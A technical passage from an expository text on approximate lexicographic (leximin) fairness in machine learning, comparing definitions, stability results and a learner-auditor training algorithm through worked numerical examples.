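This happens because the smaller the rise in group A's loss, the more B's loss can fall relative to that rise. Letting A's loss rise by 0.01 can lower B's by 0.066, almost seven times as much, and letting it rise by 0.0001 can lower B's by 0.007, seventy times as much. But each reduction for B requires a large loss on C, which doesn't count in the lexicographic order until B's loss has been minimized.

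Abernethy and colleagues note that Hartman and others appear to prove the opposite, that a sufficiently accurate search always ends close to the optimum. The two results are compatible because Hartman and others measure closeness differently.

### One tolerance for every case

The three-group example shows a weaker form of instability than these two sets. In that example, a slack of ε raises the third loss by 0.5 · ε/g, so keeping the excess below δ, where δ is at most 0.25, requires a tolerance below 2gδ. For an excess below 0.01, the tolerance must be below 0.00004 when g = 0.002 and below 0.0000004 when g = 0.00002.

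Each of these segments is therefore stable, but no single tolerance works for all of them. Diana and colleagues prove this kind of result, that every tolerance fails on some set. Abernethy and colleagues reverse the order of the quantifiers by giving a single set on which every tolerance fails.

The difference appears when the slack shrinks and the set stays the same. In each row below, the target for the third loss is 0, and the learner uses the full slack at level 1 and makes no further errors.

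| Attainable set | Third loss, slack 0.01 | Slack 0.0001 | Slack 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-group example, g = 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Two segments | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Curved convex set | 0.434 | 0.493 | 0.499 |

A more accurate search eventually solves the problem in the first row, but never in the others. Even in the first row, this is of limited help to someone who has to choose a tolerance without knowing g.

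Greater accuracy also requires much more training. If the number of training rounds again grew as 1/α⁴, tightening the tolerance α from 0.001 to 0.00004 would take about 390,000 times as many rounds.

### Which learning problems give stable sets

Classification on a finite sample always gives a stable set if the learner can randomize among classifiers. With two labels, a sample of n cases has at most 2ⁿ labelings, so even an infinite class of classifiers produces only finitely many vectors of sample losses. Their convex hull is therefore a polytope.

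The theorem guarantees some tolerance for each sample but gives no lower bound on it. In a group with m members, error rates are multiples of 1/m, so two different error rates can be as close as 1/m. If the gap in the three-group example is 1/m, keeping the third loss within 0.01 of its target requires a tolerance below 0.02/m. That limit is 0.00002 for a group of 1,000 and 0.00000002 for a group of a million. More data can therefore make the optimization problem more sensitive to small errors, even as it makes the measured losses more accurate.

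In the population, an infinite class can have infinitely many loss vectors, and their convex hull may be curved. Diana and colleagues point out that one can construct a classifier with any desired group error rates by making it disagree with the labels on the right fraction of each group. With three disjoint groups and enough distinct inputs, this works for every point of the curved set above. The resulting class is artificial, but its attainable set is unstable even with random draws.

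Regression models raise a different difficulty, because their attainable set need not be a polytope or even convex. A regression model predicts a number, and its parameters can vary continuously. Under squared loss, choosing randomly between models also has little benefit, because averaging two models' predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. Diana and colleagues therefore let their regression algorithm search over the parameters directly, so the shape of the attainable set depends on how the losses vary with the parameters.

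A model with one parameter is enough to see this. Suppose it predicts the same number θ for everyone, and the three groups have the following outcomes:

- In group A, half the outcomes are 1 and half are −1, so the average squared loss is 1 + θ².
- In group B, every outcome is 1, so the loss is (1 − θ)².
- In group C, every outcome is −0.5, so the loss is (θ + 0.5)².

As θ varies, the three losses trace a curve. The only minimax model has θ = 0, with losses of (1, 1, 0.25), so the set is stable by the argument for a single minimax vector. But the loss on A is almost flat near its minimum. A slack of 0.0001 at level 1 lets θ rise to 0.01. This lowers B's loss but raises C's by 0.0101, about 100 times the slack. With a slack of 0.000001, C's loss rises by about 0.001, or 1,000 times the slack.

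The ratio of damage to slack is at most 0.5/g in the three-group classification example with a fixed gap, but it has no upper limit in this regression example. The damage itself still shrinks to zero, so a regression problem can be stable without a polytope. It loses the general guarantee, however, and even a stable problem may have to be solved much more accurately than one would expect from its targets.

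### A lexicographic rule that varies continuously

A lexicographic rule can vary continuously with its data even though the lexicographic ordering is discontinuous. One example is the nucleolus, a rule for dividing money among the players of a cooperative game, which Schmeidler (1969) studies in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*.

In such a game, each coalition S (a group of players) has a value v(S), the amount it could obtain on its own. A division x gives the members of S a total of x(S), and the shortfall v(S) − x(S) corresponds to a group loss. The nucleolus is the division of the total that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on through all the coalitions.

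Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, work through a three-player game. Together the players can obtain 42. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} can obtain 20, 30 and 40 respectively, and a single player can obtain nothing. An equal split of 14 each leaves the pair {2, 3} 12 short of what it can obtain on its own. The nucleolus is (4, 14, 24), which leaves each pair 2 short.

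If the value of the pair {2, 3} rises from 40 to 40.3, the three pairs again have equal shortfalls at the optimum, now 2.1 each, and the nucleolus becomes (3.8, 14.1, 24.1). This increase of 0.3 changes no player's payment by more than 0.2.

The same holds in general, for a reason that also explains the trouble with classifiers. Changing the game changes only the constants v(S). Paying player 1 one more unit still reduces the shortfall of every coalition containing player 1 by one unit, so the trade-offs between coalitions are the same in every game with the same number of players.

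Because of these fixed trade-offs, a single weighted sum can replace the lexicographic comparison. Sudhölter and Peleg note that, by a 1972 result of Kohlberg's, the nucleolus uniquely minimizes a certain weighted Gini index, which is a sum of sorted values with fixed weights. (They call it the prenucleolus, to distinguish it from a version that also guarantees each player at least what they could obtain alone.) Only finitely many rankings of the coalitions are possible, so if the weights fall steeply enough, the same weights work for every game with a given number of players. The weighted sum varies continuously with both the division and the game. It has only one minimizer, which stays bounded under small changes to the game, so the nucleolus also varies continuously with the game.

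The weights can still work here even though no single score can represent the lexicographic ordering on all vectors. They only have to identify the best division, and the shortfalls in a game cannot all vary freely and independently.

In the classification example, by contrast, a change in the data can alter the trade-offs themselves. The gap g is the rate at which group A's loss rises as the learner draws h₂ more often. When g goes from 0.002 to −0.002, drawing h₂ more often lowers group A's loss instead of raising it, and the optimal probability p jumps from 0 to 0.996.

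If the data could only add a constant to each group's loss, the example would behave like the nucleolus. If g stays at 0.002 and the loss on B rises by 0.01 under both classifiers, the largest loss is smallest where the losses on A and B are equal. Then 0.5 + 0.002p = 0.51 − 0.5p, so p rises from 0 to about 0.02. The loss on C changes by only 0.01, although the added constant is five times as large as g.

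## Definitions that accept any sequence of small errors

The naive definition compares every model with one list of targets, but a tiny error can make that list very different. The first repair lets the targets change with the errors. The slack allowed at one level affects which models remain, and the later targets come from those models. A model passes if some sequence of small slacks leads to it.

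### Carrying slack from level to level

Diana and colleagues introduced this idea, and Henzinger and colleagues gave a stricter and simpler version. Choose a tolerance ε and, for each level j, a slack αⱼ between 0 and ε. Then run the exact recursion with those slacks:

- S₀ is the whole model class.
- Sⱼ is the set of models in Sⱼ₋₁ whose j-th largest loss is at most αⱼ above the smallest j-th largest loss in Sⱼ₋₁.

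A model is a *recursive approximation* with tolerance ε if at least one choice of slacks keeps it in the last set, S_K. Setting every slack to zero gives the exact rule, so an exactly lexifair model qualifies. A larger ε only adds choices of slack, so a model that qualifies at one ε also qualifies at any larger ε. The largest loss of a qualifying model is within ε of the minimax loss.

In the three-group example with g = 0.002 and ε = 0.001, using the full slack at level 1 leaves every mixture with p from 0 to 0.5. With no slack at level 2, only the even draw remains, and its third loss of 0.25 becomes the third target. The even draw fails the naive definition at this level, but it passes here because the target depends on the slack used at earlier levels.

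The same argument applies to the other mixtures. If the slack is 0.002p at level 1 and zero at later levels, the only model left is the mixture that draws h₂ with probability p. For any p up to 0.5, this slack is at most 0.001, so the mixture passes. For p above 0.5, the mixture's largest loss exceeds 0.501, so it fails at level 1.

The definition requires only one choice of slacks to work. If every slack were fixed at 0.001, h₁ would be eliminated at level 2, because its second loss is 0.5 and the even draw's is 0.25. But h₁ is the exact optimum, so a rule with fixed slacks is not a relaxation of the exact rule.

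### A separate slack for each model

The original version by Diana and colleagues (Definition 3 in their paper) is looser in two ways. It gives each model h its own slack αⱼ(h) at level j, which may be as large as ε. It also adds a further ε in the final test, so that h passes if, at every level j,

sⱼ(h) ≤ (smallest sⱼ in Sⱼ₋₁) + αⱼ(h) + ε.

The model h does not have to belong to the sets Sⱼ itself, and it may exceed a target by as much as 2ε.

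With the extra ε, the test becomes the naive definition when all the slacks are zero, so every model that satisfies the naive definition also passes this test. The recursive approximation lacks this property. At a tolerance of 0.002, the naive definition accepts h₂, whose sorted losses are (0.502, 0.5, 0). The recursive approximation rejects it because the even draw's largest loss is smaller (0.501) and its second-largest loss is much smaller (0.25).

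In this example, however, the looser test excludes nothing, and even h₂ passes with a tolerance of 0.001. If every slack is zero except h₂'s slack at level 1, which is 0.001, then S₁ contains only h₁, and the later targets are 0.5 and 0, which h₂ meets exactly. Its largest loss is 0.002 above the first target, which its slack and the extra ε together cover. The remaining mixtures with p above 0.5 pass by a similar argument, because drawing h₂ with probability p gives the same second and third losses as drawing it with probability 1 − p.

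The table gives the values of p that pass each test when g = 0.002.

| Definition | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 to 0.002 | 0 to 0.004 and 0.996 to 1 |
| Recursive approximation | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.504 |
| Model-dependent slack, with the extra ε | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Doubling the tolerance barely changes the middle row. When p is above 0.5, moving it back towards the even draw lowers both the largest and the second-largest loss, so p can rise only a little before it exceeds what the tolerance allows.

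Henzinger and colleagues observe that the algorithms of Diana and colleagues return models that meet the stricter, recursive definition. The model-dependent slack matters mainly for sampling noise, where it may also be too permissive.

### The same definition as a condition on trade-offs

In an exactly lexifair model, no position can improve unless a worse-off position gets worse. Henzinger and colleagues relax this condition. A model h is a *trade-off approximation* with tolerance ε if every model h′ that lowers the i-th largest loss by more than ε has a larger loss than h at some earlier position j < i.

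The improvement has to exceed ε, but the harm can be of any size. Henzinger and colleagues show that if the harm also had to exceed ε, sometimes no model would pass.

They also prove that the trade-off approximations and the recursive approximations are the same models. The short proof shows where a common slack is needed.

First, suppose h is a trade-off approximation. At each level, let the slack αⱼ be the difference between sⱼ(h) and the smallest j-th loss in Sⱼ₋₁, which is just enough to keep h. Then Sⱼ contains exactly the models that do no worse than h at each of the first j positions, so h is in the final set. No slack exceeds ε, because if αᵢ did, some model in Sᵢ₋₁ would beat h by more than ε at position i while doing no worse at any earlier position. That would contradict the trade-off condition.

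Conversely, suppose h stays in the set at every level with slacks of at most ε, and some h′ has a loss more than ε lower than h's at position i. If h′ were in Sᵢ₋₁, the smallest i-th loss in that set would be more than ε below h's, and h would have been removed at level i. So h′ was removed at an earlier level j. The same cap applied to both models at that level, and h met it while h′ exceeded it, so h′ has a larger loss than h at position j, as the trade-off condition requires.

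The last step fails if each model has its own slack, because h′ could then have a lower cap than h and be excluded despite its smaller loss.

The models that Abernethy and colleagues' level-by-level search can return with tolerance ε are exactly the trade-off approximations with tolerance ε. A learner whose error in each round is at most ε therefore always ends with a model that satisfies the trade-off definition, even when the attainable set is unstable. No tolerance can guarantee this under the naive definition.

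Auditing also becomes simpler in one respect, because the auditor doesn't need to estimate the targets γ₁, γ₂ and so on. To check a model h, the auditor can use h's own losses as the caps. For each position k, the auditor looks for a model that does no worse than h at the k − 1 earlier positions and lowers the k-th loss by more than ε. But the auditor must enforce the caps exactly. If the search used to audit h₁ lets the largest loss rise from 0.5 to 0.501, for instance, it will find the even draw, whose second loss is lower by 0.25, and the auditor will wrongly reject h₁.

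### How much the accepted models can differ

The recursive approximation forgives small errors, but it doesn't limit how far apart the accepted models may be. With g = 0.002 and ε = 0.001, all of the following pass:

| Probability p of drawing h₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Slack used at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5005 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
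| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The third loss can be anything from 0 to 0.25. So if we know only that a model passed, we know the loss on A to within 0.001, but the losses on B and C only to within 0.25.

Replacing the even draw with h₁ would double the loss on B, while replacing h₁ with the even draw would add only one mistake per thousand members of A. Under the definition, either harm is enough to reject the replacement, because harm at an earlier position counts whatever its size. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer the even draw, even to a learner who would gladly accept the extra mistakes on A.

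The largest accepted third loss is again 0.5 · ε/g, capped at 0.25, so a smaller tolerance narrows the range only when it is small compared with the gap. On the two-segment path, no positive tolerance helps, because points just beyond the corner still pass.

In return, a learner who doesn't know the sign of the gap can still choose a model that passes. With ε = 0.001, the even draw is a recursive approximation at g = 0.002, 0 and −0.002. Under the naive definition, a model would need a tolerance of at least 0.125 to pass in even the first two cases.

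The exact optimum at g = 0.002, h₁, is also accepted but fails if the true gap is zero, so tolerating errors in the search doesn't by itself protect against sampling noise.

### Relative errors and imperfect solvers

The additive tolerance ε suits rounding errors and training that stops early. In other problems, even minimizing the largest loss is computationally hard, and the best available method guarantees only a result within a fixed factor of the optimum. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) extends the trade-off definition to both additive and multiplicative errors.

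They were partly responding to a practical failure in a common algorithm for the exact rule, which fixes the groups' losses one at a time, each as soon as it can't fall any further. Suppose two groups' losses must add up to at least 1, so that the optimum is 0.5 each, but the solver returns 0.51. Either group's loss could then still fall to 0.49 while the other stays at 0.51, so the algorithm fixes neither and may never stop.

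Their definition uses utilities, which for a classifier can be the accuracies 1 − sₖ(h). Let r be the share of the optimal accuracy that the solver guarantees, with r between 0 and 1. A model h′ is substantially better than h at position k if

sₖ(h) > sₖ(h′) + (1 − r) · (1 − sₖ(h′)) + ε.

A model passes if no other model is substantially better at some position while doing no worse at every earlier one. With r = 1, the middle term disappears and the definition becomes the trade-off approximation. With r = 0.9 and ε = 0, a model's loss may exceed another model's loss of 0.5 by 0.05 and a loss of 0 by 0.1. The relative error therefore allows the largest excess at the positions with the lowest losses.

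Hartman and colleagues find such a model with an algorithm that runs one round per group. Each round minimizes the next sorted loss, subject to the values obtained in earlier rounds. If the solver works directly with the sorted losses and is accurate to within r and ε in each round, the final model satisfies the definition with the same r and ε.

Suppose some h′ were substantially better than the final model at position k and no worse at any earlier position. The final model meets the caps from all earlier rounds, so h′ meets them too and was available in round k. The final model also meets the value the solver found in round k, so h′ would be substantially better than that value. The solver would then have missed that round's optimum by more than its guarantee allows, so no such h′ can exist.

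Caps on single sorted losses are awkward to optimize, however, so the practical version of the algorithm limits sums of the largest losses instead. An error can then move from one position to another. In an example from the paper, restated here for two groups, the loss on A must be at least 0.5 and the two losses must add up to at least 1. A solver with r = 0.9 may go through the following steps:

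1. In round 1 the best largest loss is 0.5, an accuracy of 0.5. The solver need only reach an accuracy of 0.45, so it may record a loss of 0.55.
2. In round 2 the best sum is 1, which leaves 0.45 for the second loss after subtracting the recorded 0.55. That is an accuracy of 0.55, and the solver need only reach 90% of it, or 0.495. Any sum up to 1.055 is therefore good enough.
3. The solver may return a loss of 0.5275 for each group.

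Another model could have had a loss of 0.5275 on A and 0.4725 on B. Compared with that model, r = 0.9 allows a second loss of at most 0.52525, so the returned model narrowly fails. It fails because the largest loss was lower than the recorded 0.55, and the sum counted this improvement toward the second position.

Hartman and colleagues prove that the damage is limited, because a model found with sums always passes with a relative factor of r²/(1 − r + r²) and an additive tolerance of ε/(1 − r + r²). For r = 0.9 the factor is about 0.89, and for r = 0.5 it is one third. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. When r = 1 the additive tolerance is still ε, so purely additive errors do not build up from round to round.

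When a randomized solver sometimes fails, the guarantee is less likely to hold with more groups, because it requires every round to succeed. With 20 groups there are 20 rounds, and if each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed about 82% of the time. Repeating each round and keeping the best result raises that probability.

### Two meanings of "close to the optimum"

Hartman and colleagues guarantee that small solver errors always produce a good approximation, while Abernethy and colleagues describe unstable sets where arbitrarily small errors leave the third loss far from its target. These results seem to conflict because the two papers use incompatible definitions of closeness, as Abernethy and colleagues explain in an appendix. Abernethy and colleagues measure how far each sorted loss exceeds that of the optimum, as the naive definition does. Hartman and colleagues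 consider an approximation good if no other solution is substantially better at one position and no worse at any earlier position.

The appendix compares the two on a set of three options. Rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.001, they are:

| Sorted losses | Within the tolerance of the optimum at every position | Trade-off approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | Yes | Yes |
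| (0.901, 0.901, 0.001) | Yes | No |
| (0.901, 0.5, 0.5) | No | Yes |

The first option is the exact optimum, and the second is almost identical to it. The third has the same largest loss as the second, but its next-largest loss is 0.401 lower. Under the lexicographic rule, the third option is better than the second, so it would be odd to accept the second and reject the third. However, someone who wants losses close to those of the exact optimum, including the zero at the end, would choose the second, because the third option's losses are very different.

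Both theorems therefore hold for the same search on the same unstable set. On the two-segment path, the search returns a model that no other model beats under Hartman and colleagues' definition, but its third loss is 0.25 above the optimum's. Their guarantee is only that each step was nearly right given the steps before it, so the final losses may not be near the optimal ones.

### A weaker definition that is easier to meet

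The 2023 algorithm needs a solver that handles the caps from earlier rounds, and the same group could not build one for several hard problems. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues therefore weakened the definition in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024). Under the new definition, which applies to random draws, a model qualifies if its sorted accuracies are lexicographically at least as good as r times those of every other model. Setting r = 0.9 in effect compares the model with rivals that work only 90% of the time and are wrong about everyone otherwise.

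This definition needs only a much simpler solver. Given a method that maximizes any weighted sum of utilities to within a factor r, the reduction produces a random draw that satisfies the definition with the same r, instead of the smaller factor in the 2023 result. For classifiers, maximizing a weighted sum of group accuracies is ordinary training with a weight on each group.

Hartman and colleagues compare their new definition with its predecessors on four options, at r = 0.9. Dividing their utilities by 1,000 and converting them to losses gives:

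| Sorted losses | 2024 definition | 2023 definition | Naive definition, with relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.99, 0.9) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (0.991, 0.991, 0.91) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| (0.991, 0.95, 0.95) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| (0.992, 0, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Every model that passes either of the older definitions passes the new one. If a model passes the new definition, so does any model that the lexicographic rule ranks above it, which is not always true of the naive definition. The last option, which removes every error for two positions but raises the largest loss from 0.99 to 0.992, fails all three definitions.

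Except when there is an exact tie at the first position, the 2024 definition requires only approximate minimax fairness. A lexicographic comparison stops at the first difference, so a model whose lowest accuracy is even slightly above r times the best possible value wins every comparison at the first position, whatever its other losses are. The classifier h₀ from the first example, which is wrong about half of every group, has the minimax loss of 0.5 and so passes for any r below 1. Under the trade-off approximation, h₀ fails for any ε below 0.25, because choosing h₁ or h₂ with equal probability lowers the second and third losses by 0.25 without raising the largest.

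## Limits on sums of the largest group losses, and the training algorithm

The recursive and trade-off definitions describe which models to accept, but not a practical way to find one. Beyond level 1, both limit a single sorted loss, and most training methods with guarantees cannot handle such a limit. Diana and colleagues instead limit sums of the largest losses, which makes training possible but does not make the targets stable.

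### Why a limit on the second-largest loss is not convex

A set of randomized classifiers is convex if it contains every classifier that chooses at random between two of its members. An algorithm that improves a model in small steps can search such a set reliably. If the set has a gap, the algorithm can get stuck on the side that doesn't contain the best classifier.

Diana and colleagues give an example with two groups and two classifiers, whose group losses are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both classifiers have a second-largest loss of 0. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives each group an expected loss of 0.25, so the second-largest loss is also 0.25. Both classifiers would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1 on the second-largest loss, but the random choice between them would not.

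The naive definition left the same kind of gap in the three-group example at a tolerance of 0.002.

In the two-group example, the gap disappears if the learner minimizes the largest loss first, because the even draw is the only minimax model and a set with one member is convex. Diana and colleagues show that the same thing happens at every level of the exact rule.

### Why sums of the largest losses are convex

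The sum of the j largest group losses of h is tⱼ(h) = s₁(h) + … + sⱼ(h). This equals the largest total loss over all sets of j groups.

For any fixed set of groups, the total for a random draw between h and h′ is a weighted average of the totals for h and h′. Those totals are at most tⱼ(h) and tⱼ(h′). If p is the probability of drawing h′, it follows that

tⱼ(draw) ≤ (1 − p) · tⱼ(h) + p · tⱼ(h′).

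If h and h′ both meet a limit on tⱼ, every draw between them meets it too.

A single sorted loss is the difference between two such sums, sⱼ = tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex. In the two-group example, t₂ is 0.5 for every mixture, but t₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at the even mixture, so the second-largest loss, t₂ − t₁, rises from 0 to 0.25.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) minimizes such a sum directly. One of its training objectives is the average of the k largest group losses, partly because a few outlier groups can make the largest loss alone uninformative.

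However, minimizing one sum can lead to a different model than the lexicographic rule. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives an example with 16 groups, in which every outcome is 0 or 1 and the model predicts the same number w for everyone. The average outcome is 0.5 in one group and between 0.86 and 1 in the others. Under squared loss, w = 0.5 minimizes the largest loss and gives every group a loss of 0.25. The sum of the five largest losses is smallest at w = 0.8, where the first group's loss is 0.34 and the other losses are between 0.04 and 0.124. Many people would prefer w = 0.8, but the lexicographic rule favors w = 0.5 because its largest loss is smaller.

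### Convex lexifairness

To keep the lexicographic priorities, Diana and colleagues limit the sums one after another, starting with the shortest. Choose a tolerance α and, for each level j and model h, a slack αⱼ(h) between 0 and α. Then define:

- F₀ is the whole model class.
- Fⱼ is the set of models h in Fⱼ₋₁ for which tⱼ(h) is at most αⱼ(h) above the smallest tⱼ in Fⱼ₋₁.

A model h satisfies *convex lexifairness* up to level ℓ if some choice of slacks gives, for every j from 1 to ℓ,

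tⱼ(h) ≤ (smallest tⱼ in Fⱼ₋₁) + αⱼ(h) + α.

This is their earlier definition with model-dependent slack, except that tⱼ replaces sⱼ. If the model class is convex and every model has the same slack, each set Fⱼ is convex as well. (More generally, the slack may be a concave function of the model.)

At zero tolerance, convex lexifairness selects exactly the same models as the exact rule. The proof is by induction on the level. At level 1, t₁ and s₁ are the same quantity, so F₁ = H₁. Now suppose that Fⱼ₋₁ = Hⱼ₋₁. Every model in this set has the same j − 1 largest losses, γ₁ to γⱼ₋₁, so

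tⱼ(h) = γ₁ + … + γⱼ₋₁ + sⱼ(h).

Only the last term differs between models, so the models with the smallest tⱼ are those with the smallest sⱼ, and Fⱼ = Hⱼ.

### What changes at a positive tolerance

This proof fails if there is any slack, because the models in Fⱼ₋₁ no longer all have the same earlier losses. Diana and colleagues say they do not know how their two approximate definitions are related when the tolerance is positive.

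If every model has the same slacks, each at most α, and h stays in the set at every level, then h is a trade-off approximation with tolerance α. If it were not, then for some k, another model h′ would do no worse than h at the first k − 1 positions and beat it by more than α at position k. The first k − 1 sums would be no larger for h′ than for h, so h′ would also be in Fₖ₋₁. Its k-th sum would be more than α below that of h, which is impossible because h is in Fₖ and no model in Fₖ₋₁ can beat it by that much. This is the purely additive case of the guarantee that Hartman and colleagues proved for searches that use sums.

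The converse is false. Take two classifiers u and v, with all random draws between them:

| Classifier | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.501 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.501 | 0.801 | 1.101 |
| v | 0.5 | 0.301 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, u is a trade-off approximation. Switching to v lowers the third loss by 0.3 but raises the second by 0.001, so the switch is not allowed under the definition. Any mixture of u and v also raises the second loss.

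Convex lexifairness rules out u. Classifier v has the smallest first sum and ties for the smallest second sum, so it stays in F₂ whatever the slacks are. The target for the third sum is then 0.801, and u exceeds it by 0.3. The definition allows an extra α, but u still passes only if α is at least 0.15.

Comparing the sums gives the more sensible result here. Choosing u over v would reduce group B's mistakes by one in a thousand but increase group C's by 300 in a thousand.

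### Sums do not remove the instability

In the original three-group example, with g = 0.002, sums seem to solve the problem that broke the naive definition:

| Model | Sorted losses | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, the exact optimum | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Even draw | (0.501, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.501 | 0.751 | 1.001 |

The third loss of the even draw is 0.25 above its target, but none of its sums exceeds its target by more than 0.001. If the naive definition used sums, with a fixed target for each, it would accept the even draw at α = 0.001, and would also do so when g is 0 or −0.002.

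This works only because the losses on B and C add up to 0.5 in every mixture. Increasing the probability of h₂ moves errors from B to C, which hardly changes the total loss for the three groups.

Now change the losses of h₂ to 0.502 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.5 on C. If p is the probability of drawing h₂, the group losses are

- A: 0.5 + 0.002p
- B: 0.5 − 0.2p
- C: 0.5p

The exact optimum is still h₁, with sums of (0.5, 1, 1). If the learner caps the largest loss at 0.501, p can again be as large as 0.5. The second sum is 1 − 0.198p over this range, so it is smallest at p = 0.5, where the sorted losses are (0.501, 0.4, 0.25) and the sums are (0.501, 0.901, 1.151).

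A slack of 0.001 at level 1 thus raises the third sum by 0.151. The total is no longer nearly constant, because each error the mixture removes on B adds 2.5 errors on C.

Fixed targets for the sums are also impossible to meet reliably. If the gap on A is 0 instead of 0.002, the optimal p is about 0.714 and the targets change from (0.5, 1, 1) to about (0.5, 0.857, 1.214). A learner that cannot tell the two cases apart needs a tolerance of at least 0.086 to find a p that meets the targets in both.

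Convex lexifairness tolerates such errors in the same way as the recursive approximation. The even draw passes because, with a slack of 0.001 at level 1, the target for the third sum is 1.151. The sums provide the convexity that the training algorithm needs.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

The algorithm works through the levels in order. At level j, it takes the estimates η₁ to ηⱼ₋₁ from earlier levels and searches for the smallest ηⱼ for which some model keeps every sum of r group losses at or below ηᵣ, for each r from 1 to j.

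Each set of at most j groups has its own limit. At the last level, this includes every non-empty set, so K groups have 2ᴷ − 1 limits. Three groups have 7 limits, and 20 groups have 1,048,575.

Diana and colleagues treat this problem as a game between two procedures, the learner and the auditor. The learner chooses a model and a value of ηⱼ. The auditor chooses a penalty rate for each limit, with a total budget B. The learner's cost is ηⱼ plus the penalties, where each penalty is the rate times the amount by which the sum exceeds its limit. One round goes as follows:

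1. The learner proposes a model and a value of ηⱼ.
2. The auditor sorts the group losses from largest to smallest and computes the running totals. It compares the total of the r largest losses with η_r, for each r up to j.
3. If every total is within its limit, the auditor sets all penalties to zero. Otherwise it spends its whole budget on the total with the largest excess. Each group in that total gets weight B, and every other group gets weight 0.
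4. The learner adjusts its model to reduce the weighted sum of group losses. It also raises ηⱼ if the penalized total contains j groups, and lowers it otherwise.

After many rounds, the algorithm averages the learner's proposals. The average model and the average ηⱼ are its results for level j.

The auditor can sort the groups by loss instead of checking every limit, because the r groups with the largest losses have the largest total of any r groups. If that total is at most η_r, so is the total of every other set of r groups. With 20 groups, the auditor checks at most 20 running totals instead of more than a million sums.

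For example, suppose the algorithm is at level 3 with η₁ = 0.5 and η₂ = 1, and the learner proposes η₃ = 1 and the modified h₂. The sorted losses are (0.502, 0.5, 0.3), so the running totals are 0.502, 1.002 and 1.302. These exceed their limits by 0.002, 0.002 and 0.302, so the auditor gives all three groups weight B. With equal weights, h₁ has a total loss of 1 and h₂ has 1.302, which pushes the learner towards h₁.

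The learner therefore does ordinary training with a weight on each group. The weights can change abruptly from round to round, whereas multiplicative-weights methods change them gradually.

### Why the algorithm averages the proposals

The learner can keep alternating between classifiers. In the earlier example, one classifier is wrong on 40% of group A and none of group B, and the other is wrong on 40% of group B and none of group A. At level 1, the auditor penalizes loss on A when the learner proposes the first classifier, and loss on B when it proposes the second. Each proposal has a largest group loss of 0.4, but if the learner proposes both equally often, a classifier drawn at random from its past proposals has an expected loss of 0.2 on each group, which is the minimax value.

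A theorem by Freund and Schapire generalizes this. A player's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice it could have repeated in every round. If both players have low regret per round, their average choices form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its choice. An auditor that responds optimally to each proposal has no regret, so the analysis mainly has to bound the learner's regret.

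Diana and colleagues then convert the equilibrium into a fairness guarantee. Let M be the largest possible loss on one case. At level j:

- The estimate ηⱼ is at most 2ν above the smallest value achievable under the earlier estimates.
- For every r up to j, the model's sum of r largest losses exceeds η_r by at most (jM + 2ν)/B.

The proof of both bounds starts with a model that satisfies every limit. Such a model has no penalties, so at equilibrium the learner's objective is at most ν above the optimal ηⱼ. The auditor's choice is also within ν of its best response. Since penalties can only increase the objective, ηⱼ is at most 2ν above its optimum. If some sum exceeded its limit by x, the auditor's best response would add a penalty of B · x. The optimal ηⱼ is at most jM, so B · x is at most jM + 2ν.

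Setting ν = α/2 and B = (α + jM)/α makes both bounds equal to α, so the model is convex lexifair with tolerance α.

The guarantee allows the model to exceed the estimates slightly, so it does not by itself imply the stricter trade-off definition. With estimates of 0.5, 1 and 1 and α = 0.002, the guarantee would allow sorted losses of (0.501, 0.501, 0). If the even draw from the original example is also available, that model fails the trade-off definition, because the even draw has the same largest loss and half the second-largest.

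### Regression and the number of rounds

For regression, the learner uses gradient descent. In each round it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted loss, then projects them back into the permitted range if necessary.

The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. The algorithm can then average the parameters over the rounds and return a single deterministic model. By convexity, each group's loss under this model is at most its average loss over those rounds.

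The number of rounds at level j is

Tⱼ = 4j² · (GD + M)² · (2α + jM)² / α⁴,

where D is the largest distance between two permitted parameter vectors and G is a bound on the size of the loss gradient. With G = D = M = 1 and α = 0.05, level 1 requires 4 · 2² · 1.1² / 0.05⁴ = 3,097,600 rounds. The number rises steeply at later levels and smaller tolerances:

| Level | Rounds for α = 0.05 | Rounds for α = 0.005 |
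|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 million | 26 billion |
| 2 | 45 million | 414 billion |
| 3 | 221 million | 2.1 trillion |

The number of rounds grows roughly as 1/α⁴ for two reasons. A smaller α requires a more accurate equilibrium and a larger penalty budget, which makes the learner's costs vary more. The number of rounds grows as (B/ν)², where the penalty budget B is roughly proportional to 1/α and the equilibrium's error tolerance ν to α.

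These numbers come from a worst-case bound, and a run may get close to equilibrium much sooner. Each round takes little computation, since it needs only the group losses, a sort and one gradient step.

### Classification

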